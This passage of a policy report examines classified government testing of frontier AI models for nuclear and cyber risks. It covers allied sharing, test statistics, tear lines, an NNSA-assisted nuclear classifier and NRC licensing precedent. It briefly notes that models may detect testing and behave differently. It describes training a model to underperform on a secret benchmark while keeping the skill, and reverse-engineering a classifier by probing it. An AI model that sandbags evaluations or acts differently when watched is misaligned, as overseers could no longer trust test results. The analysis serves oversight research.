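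The AI Office buys much of its expertise from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. One lot was for modelling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and building tests for them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, including members of a scientific panel that the Act created. Contractors can write good chemistry questions, as Scale AI did for the Commerce Department, but they would not have the classified information needed to check answers about nuclear weapon design.

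The Commission can hold classified material under its own secrecy levels, which go up to EU Top Secret, and relies on national authorities to vet its staff. Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect any classified information it receives. But the Act does not entitle the AI Office to receive such information, so a member state or an ally would have to choose to share it.

### What can cross borders

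Countries can easily share unclassified results. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access, findings and staff. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together later that year. In 2025 they looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and according to CAISI (2025), both companies made improvements as a result. Britain has since agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany.

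The most detailed joint test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the two institutes' assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to become public. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models, with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers also warned that the simulated network had no defenders or alarms.

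Sharing American models is more awkward, because a decision in Washington that has nothing to do with Britain can cut off a British test programme's access to a model. As written, Lutnick's export-control letter in June barred the British institute's testers from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By late July the controls had been lifted, and the testers were running Mythos 5 with its filters off.

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", so the NSA could pass its classified results on hacking to GCHQ without a new treaty. The partners' public statements are general. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies warned that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations in both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk* is a call for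 business leaders to prepare, and readers can't tell from it which tests, if any, informed the warning.

Sharing is most restricted for nuclear information. Under a 1958 agreement on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defence, the United States and Britain exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, including designs. One of its purposes is to judge what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons, which could arguably include judging how a model might help them. If so, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico could discuss a model's answers with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, though neither government has announced doing this. The agreement requires each country to keep the other's information from unauthorised people and from third countries. The AI Security Institute's staff would therefore need specific authorisation to see American information, however high their clearances,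 and Britain would need American consent to pass it to the AI Office in Brussels.

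## What classified tests add and how far they can be trusted

Classified tests are slow to set up, and governments find the results hard to share even with close allies. Agencies run them anyway because open testers lack intelligence about real adversaries, judges who know which mistakes matter, and correct answers to the hardest questions. These resources matter more in some subjects than in others, and a small or hurried test can waste them.

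### What secrecy adds

When the correct answers are classified, graders without access to them can tell whether a model's answer sounds competent but not whether it is right. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so these graders will often give too much credit. They can also mark down a correct answer because it contradicts an error that public books have repeated for decades.

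Cleared specialists also know which gaps in a model's answer matter. Suppose a model correctly describes nine steps of a ten-step process. An outsider might score the answer at 90%, but someone who has done the work would ask which step is missing. The answer is almost as useful as a complete one if any competent machinist could supply that step, but of little use if the step held up a national programme for years. Specialists rarely write such judgements down, so a laboratory can't just give outside graders a checklist.

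Intelligence about real adversaries helps testers decide what to ask a model. The uplift a model gives depends on what the person using it already has, and a spy agency may know that a particular group has a trained chemist but can't get a certain ingredient. Testers can then ask the model about that obstacle. Without the intelligence, they have to imagine an adversary, who may be far better or worse equipped than the real one.

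Secrecy adds less to hacking tests, which don't need a secret answer key or cleared judges. But an intelligence agency knows of unpatched flaws it can test against, and it knows how well real targets defend themselves. By contrast, the simulated network on which the American and British centres tested Kimi K3 had no defenders or alarms.

### The public substitutes

Multiple-choice questions on unclassified topics are the cheapest substitute. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) is a public set for testing how well language models know nuclear science, and follows a set that researchers wrote by hand in 2023. The 222 questions that OpenAI put to its o1 model were more closely related to weapons but still used only unclassified material. Low scores on such sets are much more informative than high ones. A model that can't handle ordinary reactor physics is unlikely to help a weapons programme, but a good nuclear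 engineering student would also score well, and very few such students could design a weapon. As models improve, more of them score high, so the tests become less informative.

A developer can also hire specialists from universities and industry after checking their backgrounds, as OpenAI did with nine people for o1. These specialists can follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible with a question set alone. But most of them don't know the relevant classified information, and those who do, such as retired weapons designers, aren't allowed to tell an uncleared company that its model got a detail right.

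Testers can instead keep to subjects where public knowledge is good enough. This works fairly well in chemistry and biology, where many academics know what makes a dangerous substance hard to produce. Scale AI, for example, wrote the DualChem questions with the Commerce Department's centre. The approach works less well for nuclear weapons, because the best experts work for governments.

A computer can run thousands of open-test questions on each new version of a model, and anyone with the questions can repeat the test. It probably makes sense to screen every model with open tests and save the cleared experts for models that do well.

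### What the 2025 workshops concluded

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together to find out how far developers could get without access to classified information. The experts suggested asking whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant, instead of whether it could help design a bomb.

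Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) gives the fuller account of the meetings. The experts expected models to help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. Regulators and courts publish a great deal about nuclear plants, most of it too technical for an ordinary attacker to use. A model could search it for weak points and perhaps guess what officials had blacked out. Attackers would probably still have to get inside the best-guarded sites. Some participants doubted that this danger was new, because older software could also sift large amounts of data. The meetings produced expert opinion but no measurements, so they couldn't settle that question.

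The Frontier Model Forum found that companies without realistic details of threats and weaknesses struggle to work out how harm might occur, design tests for it, or decide which results should worry them. The Forum wants to develop tests that need no secret information, but it may not publish everything it learns. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it releases material on this subject only after expert review, because a publication could itself spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

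The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap between the two fields. It describes a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, where participants said that policymakers often don't know enough about models to write precise rules, while developers don't know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave in them. The roundtable was mainly about AI in nuclear command systems, not bomb-makers, but the lack of knowledge that participants described also affects testing. The policy options included regular channels between developers, the national laboratories and outside experts.

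### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater" (Gault 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, a safeguard against revealing them has nothing to block.

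Many nuclear security experts argue instead that the main obstacle to a terrorist bomb is getting the material. Lackner and Kara think a terrorist group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon but might build a crude device using public information. Plutonium and enriched uranium, however, are mostly behind armed guards and barriers. On this view, even a chatbot that explained crude bomb design perfectly would tell the group little it couldn't already find out, and governments would do better to spend the money on guarding the material.

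Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that developers concentrate too much on the worst cases. Brobst points out that no terrorist has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological attack, while guns and ordinary explosives kill thousands of people every year. The Islamic State group has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Brobst wants developers to treat conventional weapons as about as important as the worst cases.

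Khlaaf's argument assumes that a model can only repeat secrets it has read. Howard Morland and John Aristotle Phillips, working without secret files, both produced material that the government treated as secret. A model that has read far more physics than either of them might do the same, and only someone who knows the secret answers can determine whether any model does.

The argument about nuclear material holds for terrorist groups, at least for now, but less so for a government with its own enrichment plant. It is a good reason to test whether models help people steal or enrich uranium before testing whether they help with the bomb itself. Brobst's own examples suggest how much knowledge can matter once materials are easy to get. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing killed five, and Brobst attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and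 logistics. If a group obtained nuclear material, its knowledge of bomb design would matter a great deal too.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers put 100 dangerous requests to a model and get no dangerous answers. If the model's true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. With 300 requests, the limit falls to about 1%. When no answers are dangerous, dividing three by the number of requests gives the approximate limit.

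| Probes, all answered safely | Highest likely rate of dangerous answers | Chance of at least one in 100 more attempts at that rate | Grading time at ten minutes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 500 hours |

Anthropic and the NNSA tested their nuclear classifier on 300 artificial prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2025), so 300 is a realistic test size. A failure rate of 1% is not very reassuring, because a patient user can easily make 100 attempts. Testing enough prompts to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take one specialist more than twelve working weeks, if each answer takes ten minutes to grade.

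These limits assume that the probes are independent. If the 300 probes are ten questions, each worded thirty ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording, the testers have learned little more than they would from ten probes, and the limit rises to about 26%. The limits also apply only to requests like the ones the testers made. An attacker with a jailbreak that nobody tried may do much better.

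If graders recognise only half of the dangerous answers, the limit for 300 probes doubles to about 2%. Cleared experts should miss fewer, which is the best statistical argument for using them. A public team that grades ten times as many answers can make up for missing half of the dangerous ones if it misses them at random, but no number of probes can make up for a kind of dangerous answer that it never recognises.

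The same arithmetic applies to Brobst's point that nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack. Eighty years without one is consistent with a yearly chance of nearly 4%, if the chance has stayed the same. There are other reasons to think it is lower, such as the difficulty of getting the material, but the lack of attacks alone is only weak evidence of that.

### Why testers may miss what a model can do

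Few people are qualified to do this testing. Lackner and Kara found few experts in both nuclear security and frontier AI, and the weapons designers who can grade the hardest answers must also maintain the nuclear stockpile. On hacking, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut the staff of CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified benchmark, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red team top models. That overlooks the Commerce Department's centre, but if it is even roughly true, few people elsewhere in government could catch the NSA's mistakes.

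Testers also have little time. Developers who join the hacking scheme give the government up to 30 days, and the Brennan Center asks what happens if testers haven't finished by then or disagree with the developer about how serious a flaw is. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might then face legal or financial retaliation.

A hurried team may also underestimate a model because it lacks the skill to bring out the model's full abilities. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The agents had extra training and help from human experts. A government team has about as long, and it must also run its benchmark and write up the results. If it only tests the model as delivered, its score could be well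 below what a determined attacker would get in the same month. A safety case that relies on a low score therefore needs to show how hard the testers tried to get a higher one.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, describes a shortage of advanced chips on classified networks that kept the NSA, the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT there. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for more computing power, which Congress still had to fund, and moved $800 million from other budgets to get some sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait because companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to secret work. The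 agencies could run some tests on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. Until the chips arrive, classified testing may be least available for the newest models, which need it most.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Slater considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, meaning that models solved so much of them that scores no longer showed which model was better. The Axios article also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warned that models took only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Secrecy keeps the answers out of a model's training data but doesn't make the questions harder. The NSA's benchmark was due by 1 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have made the benchmark harder since.

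A 2024 answer key for testing a model's nuclear knowledge is still right, because the physics doesn't change. But an answer that gave a bomb-maker real help in 2024 may add little now that free tools are better, so testers who still compare models with 2024's tools will overstate the danger of each new model.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025) reports growing evidence that models have abilities that could complicate testing before release.

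Outside researchers could catch some of these errors if they could repeat the tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes between checking how someone carried out an assessment and testing its conclusions with independent methods. A cleared inspector could check how a secret test was run, and might find a misread score or a badly installed model. But an inspector who follows the original procedure will repeat any mistake built into it, such as a threshold in the wrong place. To catch those mistakes, the government needs a second team that writes its own questions.

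Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so each could write and grade its own test of the same model before comparing results. The NNSA has not announced any such comparison. For hacking, officials can already compare the NSA's secret scores with those that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes, but the public can see only the British scores. The Congressional Research Service also found that the Commerce Department's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

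### Testers who are also customers

The NSA helps write the hacking benchmark, its director decides which models meet it, and the agency uses models from the same companies in its own work. In May, officials were finalising a classified contract that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, partly because of the chip shortage. The contract was to keep the model away from Americans' data, and the White House hoped to use it as a template for other companies.

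An agency in this position has reasons to be too lenient or too strict. It might go easy on a company whose product it depends on. It might also be too strict, because a strict verdict limits who else can use a strong hacking tool while the government keeps its own access. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has also been fighting Anthropic in court over the designation, so a harsh score for an Anthropic model would look suspicious even if it was correct. DiMolfetta reports that a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

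A heavy user of a model also has good reason to want to know accurately what it can do. The conflict of interest matters most where officials use judgement, such as when they set the threshold or decide what to tell a developer. The White House has somewhat reduced dependence on any one supplier by encouraging national security agencies to buy from several.

The nuclear laboratories have similar ties. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a $150 million programme, funded through 2026, in which the Energy Department's laboratories work with industry to build AI models. Developers want to train on the laboratories' decades of scientific data and on the new data their supercomputers can produce. A laboratory that later tested a model it had helped to train would partly be evaluating its own work. The NNSA could assign the test to another laboratory,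 though all three of its weapons laboratories have AI projects.

### Outside assessors

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would separate some of these roles. The Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reprints the proposal and introduces Liu as one of the fellows. Under the proposal, the assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by universities or non-profit groups. Liu names four that already do secret work on computing or security: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

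The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the June order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a suitable centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated, secure facility and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsoring agency a classified report on methods, results and limitations. For each standard, the report rates the model as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
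5. The NSA director reads the report and makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" rating is a good idea because testers who must answer yes or no can't report that a score is too close to call. The written record would also make it harder for a director to overrule the evidence without anyone in government noticing.

Liu argues that under the present arrangement the NSA might label a model that doesn't deserve the label, which would take up the developer's time, or miss one that does. Developers may also decide that joining isn't worth the trouble, because they can't see the benchmark or check that officials apply it equally to every company. The centres can't take money from the developers they assess, so they would have no commercial reason to favour them.

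Liu estimates that the government should plan for $30–75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing, and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the higher first-year figure is less than 1% of the $9 billion that the White House approved for chips. The Defense Department and the centres would have to refine these rough estimates, and a one-year pilot would cost less. Liu accepts that involving another organisation would add delay, but thinks the gain in credibility is worth it. Under a 30-day limit, though, passing a model and a report between offices would leave less time for testing.

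The plan's main precedent is FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. The assessors report their findings, and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a company that fails can dispute the finding, while under the plan a developer whose model exceeded a secret threshold still could not.

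The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu notes that all four are sponsored by agencies responsible for carrying out the June order, and presents this as an advantage because the contracts and secure facilities already exist. But a centre that embarrassed the NSA would also embarrass part of its own sponsor's department. And because the centres would apply the agencies' benchmark rather than write their own, they would be more likely to catch a badly run test than a bad benchmark.

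The Federation of American Scientists has separately proposed a National AI Laboratory, which would be a centre of the same legal type under the Commerce Department. If Congress gave it cleared staff and let it write its own questions, it could disagree with the NSA without risking its main contract.

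## How classified findings reach AI developers

A secret test improves safety only if somebody at the company changes the model or its safeguards because of it. Most of the engineers who could do that have no clearance, and many are foreign nationals, who normally can't get one. Officials therefore have to decide how much of a finding to put into a form that these engineers may read. From the least disclosure to the most, they can give a company:

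- a yes or no on whether the model is over a line;
- a score or rating, with no account of the questions behind it;
- risk indicators, which are unclassified descriptions of what a worrying conversation looks like;
- a finished tool, such as a filter, that applies the government's knowledge to each case;
- the full results, which cleared employees read in a secure room.

### Classification review and tear lines

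Anything that leaves the secure facility must first pass a classification review. In the Energy Department, a trained reviewer compares each statement in the draft with the department's classification guides. The reviewer must also consider the statements together, since twenty individually harmless indicators might collectively reveal which parts of making a weapon are difficult. If the finding draws on another agency's intelligence, that agency decides what may be done with its part. Questions that the guides don't cover go to the Office of Classification, which can take 90 days to decide on new information. Anthropic took about half that time to go from first using Claude Mythos Preview internally to releasing it.

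Intelligence agencies often write a less classified version of a report, called a "tear line". It gives the substance but leaves out the sources and methods, so that readers with a lower clearance, or none, can use it. The name comes from paper reports, in which the sender could tear off the releasable text below a line. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information directs agencies to write at the lowest practicable level of classification.

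Suppose a weapons laboratory finds that a model gave the right value for some property of plutonium in 12 of 20 attempts. Both the value and the fact that the model got it right are secret. A tear line for the company might read: "The model gives useful answers about weapons materials under extreme pressure. Treat requests for numerical values in this area as high risk." Engineers would know what to block, but not which prompts worked or whether their fix had solved the problem. A strict reviewer might also remove the first sentence, because anyone who read it could ask the public model, and the company would then have an instruction without the reason for it.

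Testers doing unclassified work can give developers the prompts they used. The joint American and British tests that CAISI says led to security fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic were unclassified.

Agreed wording also helps protect a finding from distortion. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. An official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A developer would respond differently to a model that can find vulnerabilities than to one that can also exploit them. The NSA declined to comment, so the agency confirmed neither version.

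The NSA issued a public warning about encryption in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency and the Commerce Department's centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that this stayed secret for months before the warning, which the NSA followed with specific guidelines for companies. The public learned that some encryption was weaker than believed and what to do about it, but not the mathematics that an attacker would need. The NSA may not have written the warning as a formal tear line, but it was the same kind of document.

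### Verdicts and scores

A verdict without details is the easiest kind of finding to clear for release, but it gives a developer the least to act on. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it did not describe the danger. Anthropic said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive. Nobody has described that evidence as a classified test result, but a developer told only that its model had failed a classified test would be in much the same position. It could withdraw the model or dispute the finding, but it couldn't fix the fault without knowing what it was.

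A score is more useful than a verdict because the developer can compare versions of a model. If the nuclear score rises from 40 to 55, the developer has a reason to strengthen the safeguards before release, but little idea which ones. The "high-level metrics" that Anthropic says it gets from the NNSA are presumably scores of this kind. The three-way rating in Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists falls between a verdict and a score, but it would go to a government agency and not necessarily to the developer.

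Executive Order 14409 leaves officials to decide nearly everything about how findings on hacking reach developers. Section 3(a), as published in the Federal Register, has them share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It sets no deadline or format and does not require anyone to give reasons. Because it mentions researchers, officials could also show results to outside scientists. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, which is the closest the order comes to giving developers a right to an answer.

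The threshold is classified, and officials share it on the same "as appropriate" terms, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so that answer is hard to predict. The order did not classify the framework for developers, but a White House official told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration still had not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

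Timing is another problem. Axios reported that at a White House meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps testers avoid spending a month on a version that will change, but it leaves developers less time to fix any weaknesses the testers find. A developer may only be able to add a filter, when it could have changed the training if it had learned of the weakness earlier.

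### What a yes or no gives away

Officials have a legitimate reason to be vague, because a developer can combine even one-word verdicts to estimate a classified threshold. Suppose the NSA scores models from 0 to 100 and has secretly set the threshold for coverage at 61. A developer submits a model that scores 50 and learns that it isn't covered, so the threshold is above 50. A model that scores 75 is covered, so the threshold is between 50 and 75. A model at 62.5 is covered, but models at 56.25 and about 59.4 aren't. Each verdict halves the range, so after five the developer knows that the threshold lies between about 59.4 and 62.5.

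This strategy depends on the developer choosing each model after hearing the previous verdict. If the developer has to pick all five in advance, its best plan is to space them evenly, and the five verdicts narrow the threshold only to a range of about 17 points.

Real developers would do worse than this because they can't see the benchmark and would have to estimate their own scores from public tests. Verdicts close to the threshold would also depend partly on chance, since a model that solves 60% of tasks on average will often score five points higher or lower on a benchmark of 100 tasks. But a developer has many snapshots of a model from different stages of training, which already span a range of ability, and several companies could pool their verdicts.

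A company that knows the threshold to within 3 points could use it to plan releases, or to remove enough hacking skill to stay below the line, which might be what the government wants. But it could also train the model to do badly on that sort of test while keeping the skill. Officials can guard against this by limiting how many versions a developer may ask about, refusing to judge nearly identical versions, or changing the benchmark so that old verdicts are no longer informative. The phrase "as appropriate" allows these precautions, but it also allows officials to tell a company nothing for no good reason, and outsiders can't know which is happening.

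### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA's work with Anthropic went beyond scores. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff used the agency's risk indicators to build a nuclear classifier, which the company announced in August 2025.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to show the NNSA its users' conversations. So the agency supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones. The company ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. Each time the agency confirmed a label, it disclosed a small amount of information to Anthropic.

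Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The company did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the share can be calculated from these rates. All the errors were misses, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. That would mean about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

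Both rates are therefore rough. With 220 harmful prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. The test may also have overstated the classifier's accuracy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, and a system usually does better on examples like those it learned from. Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions" was too strong for such a small test.

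Anthropic first ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared the false alarms over news from the Middle East. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were trying deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. But their prompts were probably much like the test set, and a careful adversary would avoid the obvious words.

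Anthropic said the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate would be fairly easy to work out, because staff can examine the flagged conversations. The detection rate is much harder, because somebody would have to read a huge number of unflagged conversations to find the few dangerous ones. The people best able to recognise those work for the NNSA, and they would need access to Anthropic users' conversations.

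### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, which affects what a classifier's good test score means. Almost three in four prompts in Anthropic's test were harmful. On the open internet the share might be about 1 in 100,000, though nobody has published a figure. At that rate, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would catch 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 alerts would be real. The table shows how much that share depends on the false-alarm rate, starting with the highest rate still plausible after Anthropic's test.

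| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million conversations | Share of alerts that are real | Harmless test prompts needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

The last column assumes that the classifier flags no harmless prompts. Testers can easily generate 300,000 prompts, but weapons experts can't check that many labels.

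If a company closed the account after every alert, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead it to punish about 100 innocent people for every dangerous one. These would mostly be physics students, nuclear engineers, journalists and others with reason to discuss the subject. A second check greatly reduces this problem. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for staff to read. Anthropic's review of several conversations together is a check of this kind. It works best when the classifier's mistakes are random, and less well for people such as reactor engineers, whose ordinary work triggers false alarms every day.

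### Sharing the tool

Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum so that they could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The agency would then not have to repeat a year of red teaming for each company, although a different model might fail in different ways.

A classifier can reveal more than the list of indicators used to build it, because anyone who has a copy can test it without limit. By changing a prompt one phrase at a time and noting when the label changes, a user could reconstruct much of what the NNSA considers worrying, including distinctions the agency never wrote down. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the classifier on their own servers and not telling users why a conversation stopped. The greater protection is that the indicators were suitable for the company's staff to see. If the NNSA had trained the classifier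 directly on Restricted Data, the classifier might itself be secret, and Anthropic couldn't have run it on ordinary commercial machines.

### Cleared employees

A company with cleared employees can receive a classified finding in full. OpenAI says it has staff with US security clearances who work with government personnel, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies each gave House committee staff a classified briefing in April 2026, so both presumably had people cleared to discuss classified material.

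AI developers may come to employ more people with security clearances. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The companies want these recruits mainly to keep foreign spies out, but people with that background are also easier to clear again. Individuals can't apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job, which favours companies that already do classified work.

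Cleared employees can't share the details with their colleagues, but they can take ten proposed fixes into the secure room, compare them with the transcripts, and report that the fourth would have worked. Even that message needs a classification review. The colleagues then have to build a safeguard without knowing what it is for, and if it fails, they can't easily tell why. A small start-up probably has no cleared employee to send into the room.

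Citizenship is a harder limit. The June export-control letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models. According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models generally. Industry opposition kept the idea out of Trump's order.

The NSA is considering clearances for people who make discoveries, as well as for those who receive the government's findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December, cites two people familiar with proposed rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, or who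 would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's claim to decide "who sees what when" on encryption. Under the rules as described, a company's model could produce a result that most of the company's researchers weren't allowed to read.

### What the government has to protect

Developers also share secrets with the government, since handing over an unreleased model means trusting officials with their most valuable property. Section 3(b)(ii) of the June order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The unpublished framework reportedly adds secure storage, limits on which employees can use a model, and detailed logs of who does. It also involves officials from across the administration instead of a single office, so more people need monitoring.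 Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority can already face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

Section 3(b)(ii) does not mention users' data. This hardly matters for a hacking benchmark, because testers need the model, not its customers' conversations. It would matter a great deal if a company wanted a government expert to judge a real alert, because the expert would have to read what the user wrote. The NNSA and Anthropic avoided this by using invented prompts, and an Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that privacy was the reason. Anthropic has since begun keeping customer data from Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it now holds more conversations that officials might one day ask to see.

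## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants built on classified technology

Like a developer's engineers, most civilian regulators are poorly placed to read a secret report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a working procedure for this problem. It licenses privately owned plants that enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, from the 0.7% found in nature to the few per cent that most power reactors use. The plants use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, or lasers. The same kind of equipment could make material for a bomb, so much of its design is Restricted Data. NRC officials must still decide whether a plant is safe and explain their decision to people who may never learn how its main machines work.

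The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of enrichment plants is probably the closest precedent for a civilian regulator of frontier AI, though an imperfect one. An enrichment company holds the secrets and shows them to the government, whereas in a classified AI test the government holds them and the developer may never see the questions. A centrifuge plant also changes little over decades, while developers replace their best models within months. And because enrichment requires a licence, applicants accept slow procedures that an AI company could refuse.

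### The classification guide

The Energy Department, not the NRC, decides which facts about the machines are secret. Its classification guide for a technology lists topics and the level of secrecy for each, and the company's engineers and the NRC's reviewers use it to mark their documents. The NRC can't make a fact public just to simplify a hearing.

Outsiders can infer some of what a classification guide leaves unclassified from what the NRC publishes. The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) for a planned laser enrichment plant in Kentucky gives the site, the owners, the material the plant would process and the maximum enrichment of 8%. It does not explain how the lasers separate the isotopes. When a new design raises a question the guides don't answer, the company must wait for a ruling from the Energy Department's Office of Classification.

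### Clearing the people

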